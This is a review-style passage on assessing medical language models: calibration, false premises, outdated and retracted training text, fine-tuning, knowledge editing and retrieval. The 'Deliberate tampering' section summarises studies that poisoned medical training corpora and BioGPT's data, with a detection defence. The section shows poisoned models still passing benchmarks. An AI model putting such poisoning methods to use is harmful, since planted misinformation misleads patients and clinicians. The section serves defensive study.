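In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with token probability. They gave nine general models 2,522 US licensing-exam questions and asked for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The median confidence score was at least 90 for every model. GPT-3.5's was 100, although it got about 40% of the questions wrong.

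The researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70, and token probability between 0.70 and 0.87. Both signals worked best for GPT-4o, the most accurate model, and were less useful for the models that made more errors.

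### Plotting confidence against accuracy

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. To check this, an assessor sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. On this graph, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident.

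The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the graph into one number:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of those that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 95% confidence, of which 70% are correct; 30 with 75% confidence, of which 60% are correct; and 20 with 55% confidence, of which 50% are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 25, 15 and 5 points. Their average, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 18 points, so the ECE is 0.18.

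An assessor needs a measure of how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, such as the AUROC, as well as the ECE. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the errors.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of six commercial models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

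| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Newer models have since replaced all six, but the table is still good evidence that similarly accurate models can differ in calibration. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but clearly more overconfident. Calibration also improved between OpenAI generations, with GPT-5's error half that of GPT-4o.

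The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. These values are uncertain because each specialty had only 100 questions, so some bins contain few answers and chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. A threefold difference is still a good reason to check calibration in the specialty where a model will be used.

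*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) measured a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed. The best models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident, and smaller models were more so. Tests that ask models to state their confidence also find overconfidence.

Calibration figures for biomedical models are scarce. The main studies of BioGPT and BioMedLM report accuracy but not calibration, and *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that only a minority of studies across the field reported calibration. Results for small general models suggest that BioMedLM would be overconfident too, but this is an untested guess.

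Fine-tuning makes it harder to predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning raised accuracy but made models overconfident. The paper's own training method, which also controlled confidence, left the model underconfident. The model's F1 score rose from 0.819 to 0.986, while its average confidence stayed near 0.84. Each fine-tuned version of BioMedLM would therefore need its own confidence check.

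### Setting a threshold

Once an assessor has a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, a program can withhold every answer below a chosen value. Bentegeac and colleagues' figures for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model and the least accurate of their nine, show the trade-off. Of its right answers, 44% had a token probability above 92%, compared with 12% of its wrong answers. Applied to 1,000 questions, these rates give the following approximate counts:

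| Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 565 | 435 | 56.5% |
| Token probability above 92% | 249 | 52 | 82% |
| Stated confidence above 98 | 311 | 226 | 58% |

The token threshold removes 383 of the 435 errors but also withholds 316 right answers. The threshold on stated confidence is nearly useless because it removes right and wrong answers at about the same rate. Only 82% of the answers above the 92% threshold were correct, so the 92% can't be read as the chance that an answer is right.

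Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs *c*, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth showing when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With GeneTuring's penalty of 1 point per error, an answer is worth showing only if it is more likely right than wrong. At this penalty, the token threshold raises Phi-3-Mini's total from 130 points (565 − 435) to 197 (249 − 52). With a penalty of half a point, showing every answer gives a higher total than using the threshold. With a penalty of 5 points, an answer needs at least an 83% chance of being right, and even the answers above the threshold lose slightly more points than they gain. The assessor should then set a higher threshold or not use the model.

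Using one confidence threshold for all questions makes little sense, because a wrong methotrexate dose can kill, while a wrong approval date rarely matters. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, likewise argue that the value of a diagnostic system depends on its threshold and on the consequences of each kind of error.

The threshold also needs testing on questions that were not used to choose it. Bentegeac and colleagues describe no such separate set, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse. A change of language can reduce performance more. The AUROC of Phi-3-Mini's token probabilities dropped from 0.71 to 0.56 on exam questions from mainland China, where a threshold set on the US exam would have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

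BioMedLM's exam version always picks the highest-scoring option, so it can't decline to answer unless a minimum score is set. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical models in several languages, includes questions that would reveal this problem. In some, every option is wrong and the prompt suggests one of them as the answer. In others, the options are close to the truth but the correct choice is "none of the above".

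### Questions that contain an error

Sometimes a model should reject the question, as BioGPT should have when it was asked about haunted hospitals and instead supplied statistics. Medical questions can contain less obvious errors, such as a misremembered test result or a diagnosis that doesn't exist.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin". Physicians checked the cases. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. HealthDay reported that one model described the fictitious Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder with diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

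Six general models accepted an invented detail in the prompt and continued from it in 50% to 82% of cases. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the program always take the most probable token, did not significantly reduce the rate. This would be expected if the invented detail itself makes the false continuation probable.

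*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with GPT-5, found that without the warning GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, elaborating on the invented detail in 65% of cases. With the warning, its rate fell to 7.7%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 could evidently avoid most of these errors, but usually didn't without the warning. Its better calibration on exam questions therefore doesn't mean that it will challenge false information in a user's prompt. None of these results covers the models released in autumn 2026.

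The warning is unlikely to work as well on BioGPT or BioMedLM, whose base versions were not trained to follow instructions. When Gupta and colleagues instructed a fine-tuned BioMedLM not to write anything that wasn't in the document, its extraction score fell.

*Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports on a study that put more than three million queries to 20 models and found that the models accepted invented medical facts more readily when the text used professional, clinical language. BioGPT and BioMedLM were trained almost entirely on professional prose, so an assessor should write some of the false premises in the style of a journal or a hospital letter.

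Under Omar, Sorin and colleagues' scoring, a model that silently ignores "serum neurostatin" passes, even though the doctor still believes that the test exists. *MedRedFlag* (2026), which uses real questions from patients, separately scores whether the answer addresses the false assumption and whether it still supplies what the patient asked for. Suppose a patient asks how much of an antibiotic to take for a cold. An answer that explains that antibiotics don't work against colds but then gives a dose would do both, and the patient might still take the drug.

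A test that uses only invented details would also reward a model that rejects every unfamiliar term. An assessor should therefore include real medical tests, genes and diseases that few papers mention. If a model rejects the invented Helkand disease as often as the real Evans syndrome, it is just avoiding rare names. Rare items are also hard for models to answer correctly, and *SciHorizon-Gene* (2026) found that models tend to invent answers about genes with little annotation in databases.

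## Outdated, retracted and planted claims in the training text

A model can repeat false claims from its training text as well as invent them. The medical literature contains advice that later trials overturned, papers that journals have retracted (formally withdrawn) and results that other laboratories couldn't reproduce. Training gives such papers the same weight as sound ones.

### Hydroxychloroquine

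BioGPT's text on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, is the best-documented example. When prompted with "The drug that can treat COVID-19 is", BioGPT named hydroxychloroquine and added that it worked against the virus in cell culture and in animals. It then listed three approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), none of which happened.

| BioGPT's output | What the regulator did |
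|---|---|
| FDA approval in March 2020 | Authorised emergency use on 28 March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June |
| EMA approval in April 2020 | Warned on 1 April that studies had yet to show that the drug worked against COVID-19 |
| EMA approval in May 2020 | Did not approve it, and later repeated that its benefit was not established |

An emergency authorisation requires much less evidence than an approval. The FDA had to conclude only that the drug "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. It limited use to hospital patients who couldn't join a clinical trial. In its letter ending the authorisation, the FDA (2020) said that the recommended doses were unlikely to act against the virus and that a large randomised trial had found no survival benefit. EMA's notice of 1 April, *COVID-19* (2020), restricted the drug to its authorised uses, clinical trials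 and national emergency programmes. A later EMA notice kept that restriction and warned of heart problems.

BioGPT's sentence combines an outdated claim with apparent inventions. Many authors wrote in early 2020 that hydroxychloroquine might treat COVID-19, but the European approvals have no basis in the regulator's record. Cleaning the training text could reduce outdated claims but would do little about invented ones.

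Luo and colleagues presented the answer as a success because MedlinePlus, a US government website for patients, also mentions hydroxychloroquine. Hoifung Poon later told Futurism that they made this comparison to check that the output was not a hallucination. He added that BioGPT's training text predated most studies of treatments that work. Futurism replied that the MedlinePlus page warns that the drug is unlikely to be effective, and that PubMed contained contrary evidence before 2021.

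The dates support Futurism. On 14 May 2020, more than seven months before BioGPT's training text ended, the *BMJ* published a randomised trial of 150 patients in which hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no better than standard care alone. The age of the text also can't explain why BioGPT named remdesivir when prompted with "The treatment of COVID-19".

Poon gave a better explanation in the same interview: BioGPT is "not designed to weigh evidence". The training objective shows why. Suppose that a share *a* of the passages matching an opening continue with hydroxychloroquine, and that the model gives this continuation a probability *p*. Its average cost is

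$$C(p)=-a\ln p-(1-a)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *p* = *a*. The model thus learns how often authors make a claim. If 60% of the matching passages named hydroxychloroquine (a made-up figure), the ideal probability would be 60%, and a program that always picked the most probable continuation would name the drug every time.

One early source for the claim was a French report on 20 treated patients, which the FDA considered when it authorised the drug. Every later abstract that repeated the report's result would have added to the share *a*, however weak the original study was. The journal retracted the report in December 2024, four years after BioGPT's training text ended.

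As with the questions about haunted hospitals, the opening probably mattered too, because it takes for granted that such a drug exists.

### Cut-off dates and changed advice

A model's cut-off date is when its training text ends. BioGPT's is the end of 2020 and BioMedLM's is the summer of 2020. Neither model has information about later findings unless fine-tuning added it. Text from before the cut-off may also be out of date.

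In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". The models tested include two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model.

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong answers (average of the two) | "I don't know" |
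|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 3.2% | 24.4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about ten times as often as it chose each of the other two wrong answers, on average, so most of its errors were not random guesses. This may be partly because advice that experts once gave is more plausible than an answer made up for a test. Medical training did not clearly reduce these errors, since MedGemma 4B chose outdated advice as often as Llama 3.1.

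Accuracy also fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cut-off date. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear less often in the training text because authors have had less time to cite them. If so, BioGPT and BioMedLM would be weak on findings from 2019 and 2020 as well as later ones.

The questions included the guideline's year, which users rarely mention. When Guan and colleagues changed it to the older guideline's year, accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. The models therefore often failed to match advice to its date, even when the question stated it.

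In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, two biomedical models further trained on PubMed papers, on 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review called for better studies of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, the evidence supported a small benefit. For each question, the models had to label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

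PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral each gave the outdated verdict on 37% of the questions, and the six general models did so on 32% to 41%. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight relied on outdated knowledge. The evidence is weak for the two biomedical models, because choosing at random among the three labels would give the outdated verdict 33% of the time, and the margin of error with 512 questions is about 4 points. A cautious model would also appear outdated, because the most common outdated verdict was "not enough information", and always giving that answer would match the outdated verdict on 46% of the questions.

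Researchers counted how often the title of each Cochrane review appeared in Dolma, the open corpus used to train the general model OLMo. The counts fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews. When a new review overturns an old one, a model may therefore have seen the old conclusion many more times.

### Retracted papers

A model may be trained on a retracted paper without seeing the retraction notice that warns human readers. PubMed records a retraction in a separate field and often in the title, but usually leaves the abstract unchanged. The only filter Luo and colleagues describe for BioGPT removed items without an abstract, so its training text probably includes retracted papers.

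Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated how many retracted papers are in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. Of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, about 12,200 (32%) were in the collection. In health and biology, the share was 48%. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. An AI model did the checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

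Not every retracted paper contains false findings, so the number of retracted papers overstates the number of false claims. Among the matches, 27% of the retraction notices mentioned errors or unreliable results and 7% mentioned falsified or fabricated data. Others mentioned plagiarism (11%) or duplicate publication (10%), which can involve correct results.

Even when the training text mentions a retraction, a model may not connect it to the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three general models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles. Without internet access, the models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted. Their explanations were usually wrong, even when they correctly identified a retraction. They often replied only that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, as if they had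 searched the abstract instead of using their training.

The models seldom called a sound article retracted, so a "yes" from them was some evidence of a retraction, but a "no" was almost no evidence that an article was sound. An earlier study, which Chauhan (2026) summarises in *Dead Science Walking*, found that none of 6,510 ChatGPT reports on retracted or otherwise questionable articles mentioned a retraction.

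Newer tools that can search the web do better, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the retracted article, its retraction status and the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five tasks correctly for eight articles. Three tools marketed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that these three rely on databases that aren't updated often enough.

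A low count of retracted citations can also be misleading. In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek which study had reached the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in about 46. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 answers. An assessor therefore has to check that a cited paper exists before checking whether it is still valid.

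Filtering out retracted papers would still leave many false findings in the training text, because journals never retract most results that don't hold up. Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or survive replication. Rough estimates put the gap at about 35 percentage points for cancer biology and 60 for drug discovery. The drug discovery figure draws on an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies, of which only 11 held up. A model that faithfully repeated the abstracts of those studies would have been wrong about most of them, though they were not a random sample of PubMed.

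### Deliberate tampering

Someone could also plant false claims in a training corpus. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to copies of the Pile, trained models on them and compared their output with that of models trained on unaltered text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with false text about vaccines increased harmful output by 4.8%.

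The altered models scored as well as the unaltered ones on standard medical benchmarks. A broad exam has few questions on any one subject, so a handful of changed answers can go unnoticed in the average. A good score on MedQA or PubMedQA is therefore no evidence that a model's training text was free of planted claims.

The Pile also supplied BioMedLM's PubMed text. But Alber and colleagues changed only their own copies of the dataset, and did so after BioMedLM's release, so their experiment isn't evidence that anyone tampered with BioMedLM.

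As a defence, they built a program that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of knowledge triples. The program extracts triples from a passage and flags the passage if the graph doesn't contain them. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 of 85.7%. If *R* is the share found and *F* the F1 score, the precision is

$$P=\frac{FR}{2R-F}=\frac{0.857\times0.919}{2\times0.919-0.857}\approx0.80$$

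so about one in five flagged passages was harmless. The check doesn't depend on where an error came from, and could catch ordinary hallucinations as well. But it is only as current and complete as its graph. It would flag a true fact about a rare disease if the graph lacked it, and pass BioGPT's claim about hydroxychloroquine if the graph still listed the drug as a COVID-19 treatment.

The 2024 study *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* used clinical notes about breast cancer to test tampering with BioGPT's training data, and found that it could change the model's output. Hospitals that fine-tune a model should therefore control who can edit the training examples and keep a record of changes. They should also download the model from its maker's official page, since anyone can upload an altered copy elsewhere.

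### What an assessor can check

The cut-off date is the easiest item to check, but a fine-tuned model has more than one. The version of BioMedLM for patients' questions was fine-tuned on web pages that may be newer than its PubMed text. The assessor should find the date of each set of training text and list the approvals, withdrawals and guideline changes in the relevant specialty since then. A model's release date is a poor substitute because the training text can be years older.

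Assessors can trace an error further when the training text is well documented. They can search BioMedLM's training text, and they can approximately reconstruct BioGPT's because its makers described how they selected the abstracts. Chauhan proposes requiring developers of scientific AI systems to disclose their training corpora, and having tests penalise systems that cite retracted work without a warning.

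The assessor should also ask whether the developers removed or labelled retracted papers, and when. If the corpus is public, a program can compare it with the Retraction Watch database, preferably by article number, since titles can match the wrong paper. Removing a retracted paper does not remove the papers that rely on it. Gracia found that 53% of a sample of 397 retracted papers were still being cited a year or more after retraction. In a separate test on corrected EU laws, four larger models chose the right version almost every time when the prompt labelled and dated both versions, but did little better than chance without labels. It is unknown whether such labels would also help in training text.

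A test set of reversed findings measures the effect on the model's answers directly. It should separate findings that changed before the cut-off date from those that changed afterwards, and include some that never changed:

| Group | Example for BioGPT and BioMedLM | Likely reason for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed long before the cut-off | Hormone therapy to prevent heart disease after menopause, which a large trial contradicted in 2002 | Older claims outweigh the correction |
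| Reversed after the cut-off | Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, whose approval the FDA withdrew in 2023 | The training text could not contain the change |
| Unchanged | Insulin for type 1 diabetes | The model lacks the fact or misread the question |

Vladika and colleagues' questions are useful for testing whether a model repeats outdated claims, especially the questions whose verdict changed between "supported" and "refuted". The assessor should ask each question in several neutral wordings and mark each reply as current, outdated, wrong in some other way, or a refusal. If outdated replies are no more common than other wrong ones, the model is probably guessing, and newer training text alone may not help much.

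## Correcting the model or giving it sources

A team that finds a false or outdated fact in BioMedLM can fine-tune the model on corrected examples, edit the stored fact, or put a source with the right answer in the prompt. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights, while editing targets a single fact and changes few weights or none. Retrieving a source leaves the model unchanged but adds a search to every question.

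### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning works well for changing the form of a model's answers. BioMedLM learned to write organised advice in plain language from more than 53,000 patients' questions and answers. Fine-tuning a model this small takes only a single high-end graphics processor. But the advice still contained wrong numbers, and Bolton and colleagues concluded that an application for patients would need further safeguards to correct them. They didn't measure whether the training had taught BioMedLM any new facts.

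Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2, a general model from Google, with questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If none was right, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions that the training answers couldn't help it answer.

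PaLM 2 learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best score on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts then got 25.8% of the test questions right, down from 37.5% at the early stop. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues count this as a rise in hallucination, because the model gave false answers to questions it could previously answer.

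They fitted a simple formula to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned all of them should score about 36.4%. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts therefore protects the model's score, but fine-tuning then adds few facts.

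The same problem appears in newer models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as BioGPT-Large. The model learned the question-and-answer format in one or two passes. Its accuracy on facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training examples contained only known facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found more hallucination in longer answers too.

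Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts damaged a model's existing knowledge because the names involved were similar. After the model had learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random codes, even a million new facts did almost no harm. Many drug names share an ending, so new drug facts may interfere with old ones more than most new facts do, but the researchers didn't test drugs.

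They also found two ways to limit the loss of old facts. One is to update only the attention layers, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens. This kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones, so it suits a team that wants to change only the form of the answers. The other, self-distillation, penalises the model during training when its probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. With this method, the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on the old ones. Anyone who fine-tunes BioMedLM on new drug approvals should consider self-distillation and test the model on both old and new facts afterwards.

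A more demanding option is to continue the original training on more text. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) turned UMLS triples into 100 million tokens of training text. A general model gained the most, while results for an already biomedical model were mixed. BioMedLM might therefore gain little from more text like its original training data.

### Knowledge editing

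ROME (rank-one model editing) rewrites one fact in one layer of a model. To find the layer, it runs the model on a prompt such as "The active ingredient of Tylenol is" and records the model's internal values. It then scrambles the numbers that represent "Tylenol" so the model no longer gives the right answer. Next, it restores the recorded values one position and one layer at a time. The values that bring the answer back show where the model retrieves the fact. In general-purpose models, retrieval happens mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

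At that point, the model multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by a vector *k* that represents the subject. The result is a vector that carries information about the subject to later layers. ROME searches for a vector *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes *W* so that the subject's own vector, *k*\*, produces it:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k^*}$$

Multiplying *W*′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For another subject with vector *k*, the output shifts by the same correction times *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*k* / *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*k*\*. ROME computes *u* to keep this fraction small for ordinary text, but it is rarely zero. If another drug's vector is similar to the edited drug's, the model's answers about that other drug can change too.

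In-context knowledge editing (IKE) corrects a model through its prompt, without changing its weights. The prompt includes the new fact, along with worked examples of questions that the fact should affect and others that it shouldn't. The correction is easy to undo, but it takes up space in the prompt and has no effect when a program leaves it out.

Yi and colleagues tried both methods on the long-tail facts in CliKT, and ROME, which writes the answers into the model's weights, worked best. It raised BioMedLM's accuracy on these facts by about 52%, but accuracy was still 16.15% lower than on facts with at least 1,000 abstracts. Both figures must be relative, because BioMedLM started at 38.2%, and changes of that many percentage points would put its accuracy on the common facts above 100%. They imply accuracy of roughly 58% on long-tail facts and 69% on common ones.

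A further test by Yi and colleagues helps to explain these failures. They edited each fact with an unfinished sentence, such as "The active ingredient of [X] is", and then tested the model on the same sentence, a rephrased question such as "What active ingredient does [X] have?" and questions about unrelated facts. The table gives results for long-tail facts, from a model the paper doesn't name. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once.

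| Method | Right answer, edited wording | Right answer, rephrased question | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| MEMIT | 86.2% | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| IKE | 83.9% | 43.7% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 32.5% | 40.4% | 96.8% |

Fine-tuning may do better than the last row suggests. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) adapted the method for model editing and reports success on 930 medical facts, though that test had no rephrased questions.

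If a team used ROME to correct BioGPT's claim that apricitabine is a leukaemia drug, then at the rates in the table, the correction would almost always hold when a user typed the edited sentence, but would fail for about one in three rephrased questions. About one in six answers to unrelated questions would also change. Some of those answers may have been wrong before, but the test records only whether an answer changed, so the team would have to check them.

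The edit would also correct only one triple. BioGPT's false statement that apricitabine is a form of decitabine would need its own edit, and so would any wrong dose. Facts about diseases with several treatments are even harder to correct, because an edit makes one answer more likely rather than adding it to a list. After editing with ROME, BioMedLM's accuracy on long-tail facts was still 16.43% higher for one-to-one facts than for one-to-many facts. A new guideline can change dozens of facts at once, but *MedREK* (2025) notes that most medical editing methods handle one at a time.

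After each edit, an assessor should therefore ask about the corrected fact in several wordings, about its consequences, and about drugs with similar names.

### From a question to a cited answer

A typical retrieval system answers a question in four steps:

1. Its makers choose the documents, such as drug labels and guidelines, and a program cuts them into passages.
2. A second model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
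3. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into a vector as well and picks the passages whose vectors are most similar.
4. The program adds those passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer that cites them by number.

The usual measure of similarity between a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

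Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Older search methods such as BM25 compare words instead. They can miss a passage that uses a synonym but are good at matching unusual drug names.

Wang and colleagues built a collection of this kind for their rare-disease questions. They took reports on 1,324 diseases from the National Organization for Rare Disorders and split them into 9,268 passages by topic, such as symptoms, causes and treatments. With seven passages per question, found by a search method called "Meta-data", the average accuracy of their five models rose 8.1 points, from 52.8% to 60.9%. This method presumably used the disease and topic labels that the researchers had attached to each question, which a real user's question would not have. With ordinary search, the gain was 4.6 to 5.7 points.

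Databases can help far more when a question has one exact answer. In GeneTuring, GPT-4o converted 1% of database codes to gene names correctly without web access and 99% with it. But web access hardly helped with questions about single-letter DNA variants, probably because few web pages cover them. When Shang and colleagues connected GPT-4o directly to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, it located every variant correctly.

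The 2026 study *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* applied the same idea to questions about how drugs work. Its program looks up the drug and disease in 61 biomedical sources and turns the results into short sentences such as "drug X inhibits gene Y". The table shows how often two OpenAI models answered correctly with and without these sentences.

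| Questions | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 798 on the main gene behind a drug's effect | GPT-4o-mini | 51.0% | 75.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| 842 on which drug treats a disease through a given process | GPT-4o-mini | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 17.1% |

The study found no reliable overall gain on the drug questions. It counted an answer as right if the wording closely matched that of the one accepted drug. Many drugs can act on the same process, so a different drug may also have been correct, as with the treatments in CliKT.

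Retrieval also made some right answers to the gene questions wrong. It corrected 245 of GPT-4o-mini's answers but spoiled 47, about 12% of those the model had got right without it. For GPT-4o, it corrected 119 and spoiled 49. Across the study, retrieval harmed GPT-4o-mini's answers mostly because the useful sentence was lost among many vaguer ones or because the databases lacked the relevant link.

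### How retrieval fails

A search may find nothing useful. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check every step for 200 questions from patients and exam-style cases. The program retrieved 16 passages per question from PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and other sources. Only 22% of the passages supported any part of the expected answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. The search did worst on long case descriptions because it also matched details irrelevant to the answer.

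A model given sources may rely on irrelevant passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer and only 1.8 relevant ones. Citing irrelevant passages reduced accuracy more for Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two models. Its statements were true 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

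With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no error fell from 68% to 62%. With 200 questions, that drop could be chance, but retrieval didn't help in a larger test on exam questions either. In that test, Llama's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.8%, and GPT-4o's hardly changed.

A model can also misread the right passage. In one *Med-HEAL* (2026) example, a model correctly reported that a patient's haemoglobin had risen from 9.0 to 11.6, then concluded that it had not improved. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) sorted the errors of a system that reads images of pages. The search found no relevant page in 36% of them, a filter discarded a relevant page in 20%, the model misread a relevant page in 30%, and a rewritten search drifted off topic in 15%. One person did the sorting, so these shares are approximate, but they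 suggest that better search alone would leave many errors.

Counting right answers can hide these failures, because a model may answer from its weights and attach a citation that doesn't support the answer. *RAG-X* (2026) found a 14% gap between a medical system's apparent success rate and the share of answers that its evidence supported. Models also invent some citations. In Kim and colleagues' study, 38% of Llama's references were not among the passages it had received, and the researchers couldn't find 77% of these online (about 29% of all its references). A program can catch invented references by rejecting any that don't match a supplied passage.

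Kim and colleagues improved the results by filtering out irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new search query. Together, these steps raised Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA by up to 12 points over its score without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and nothing on MedQA, where it already scored 92%. Searching with a first answer is risky for a model like BioGPT, since a false description of a drug could lead the search to papers about a different drug.

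### The 1,024-token limit

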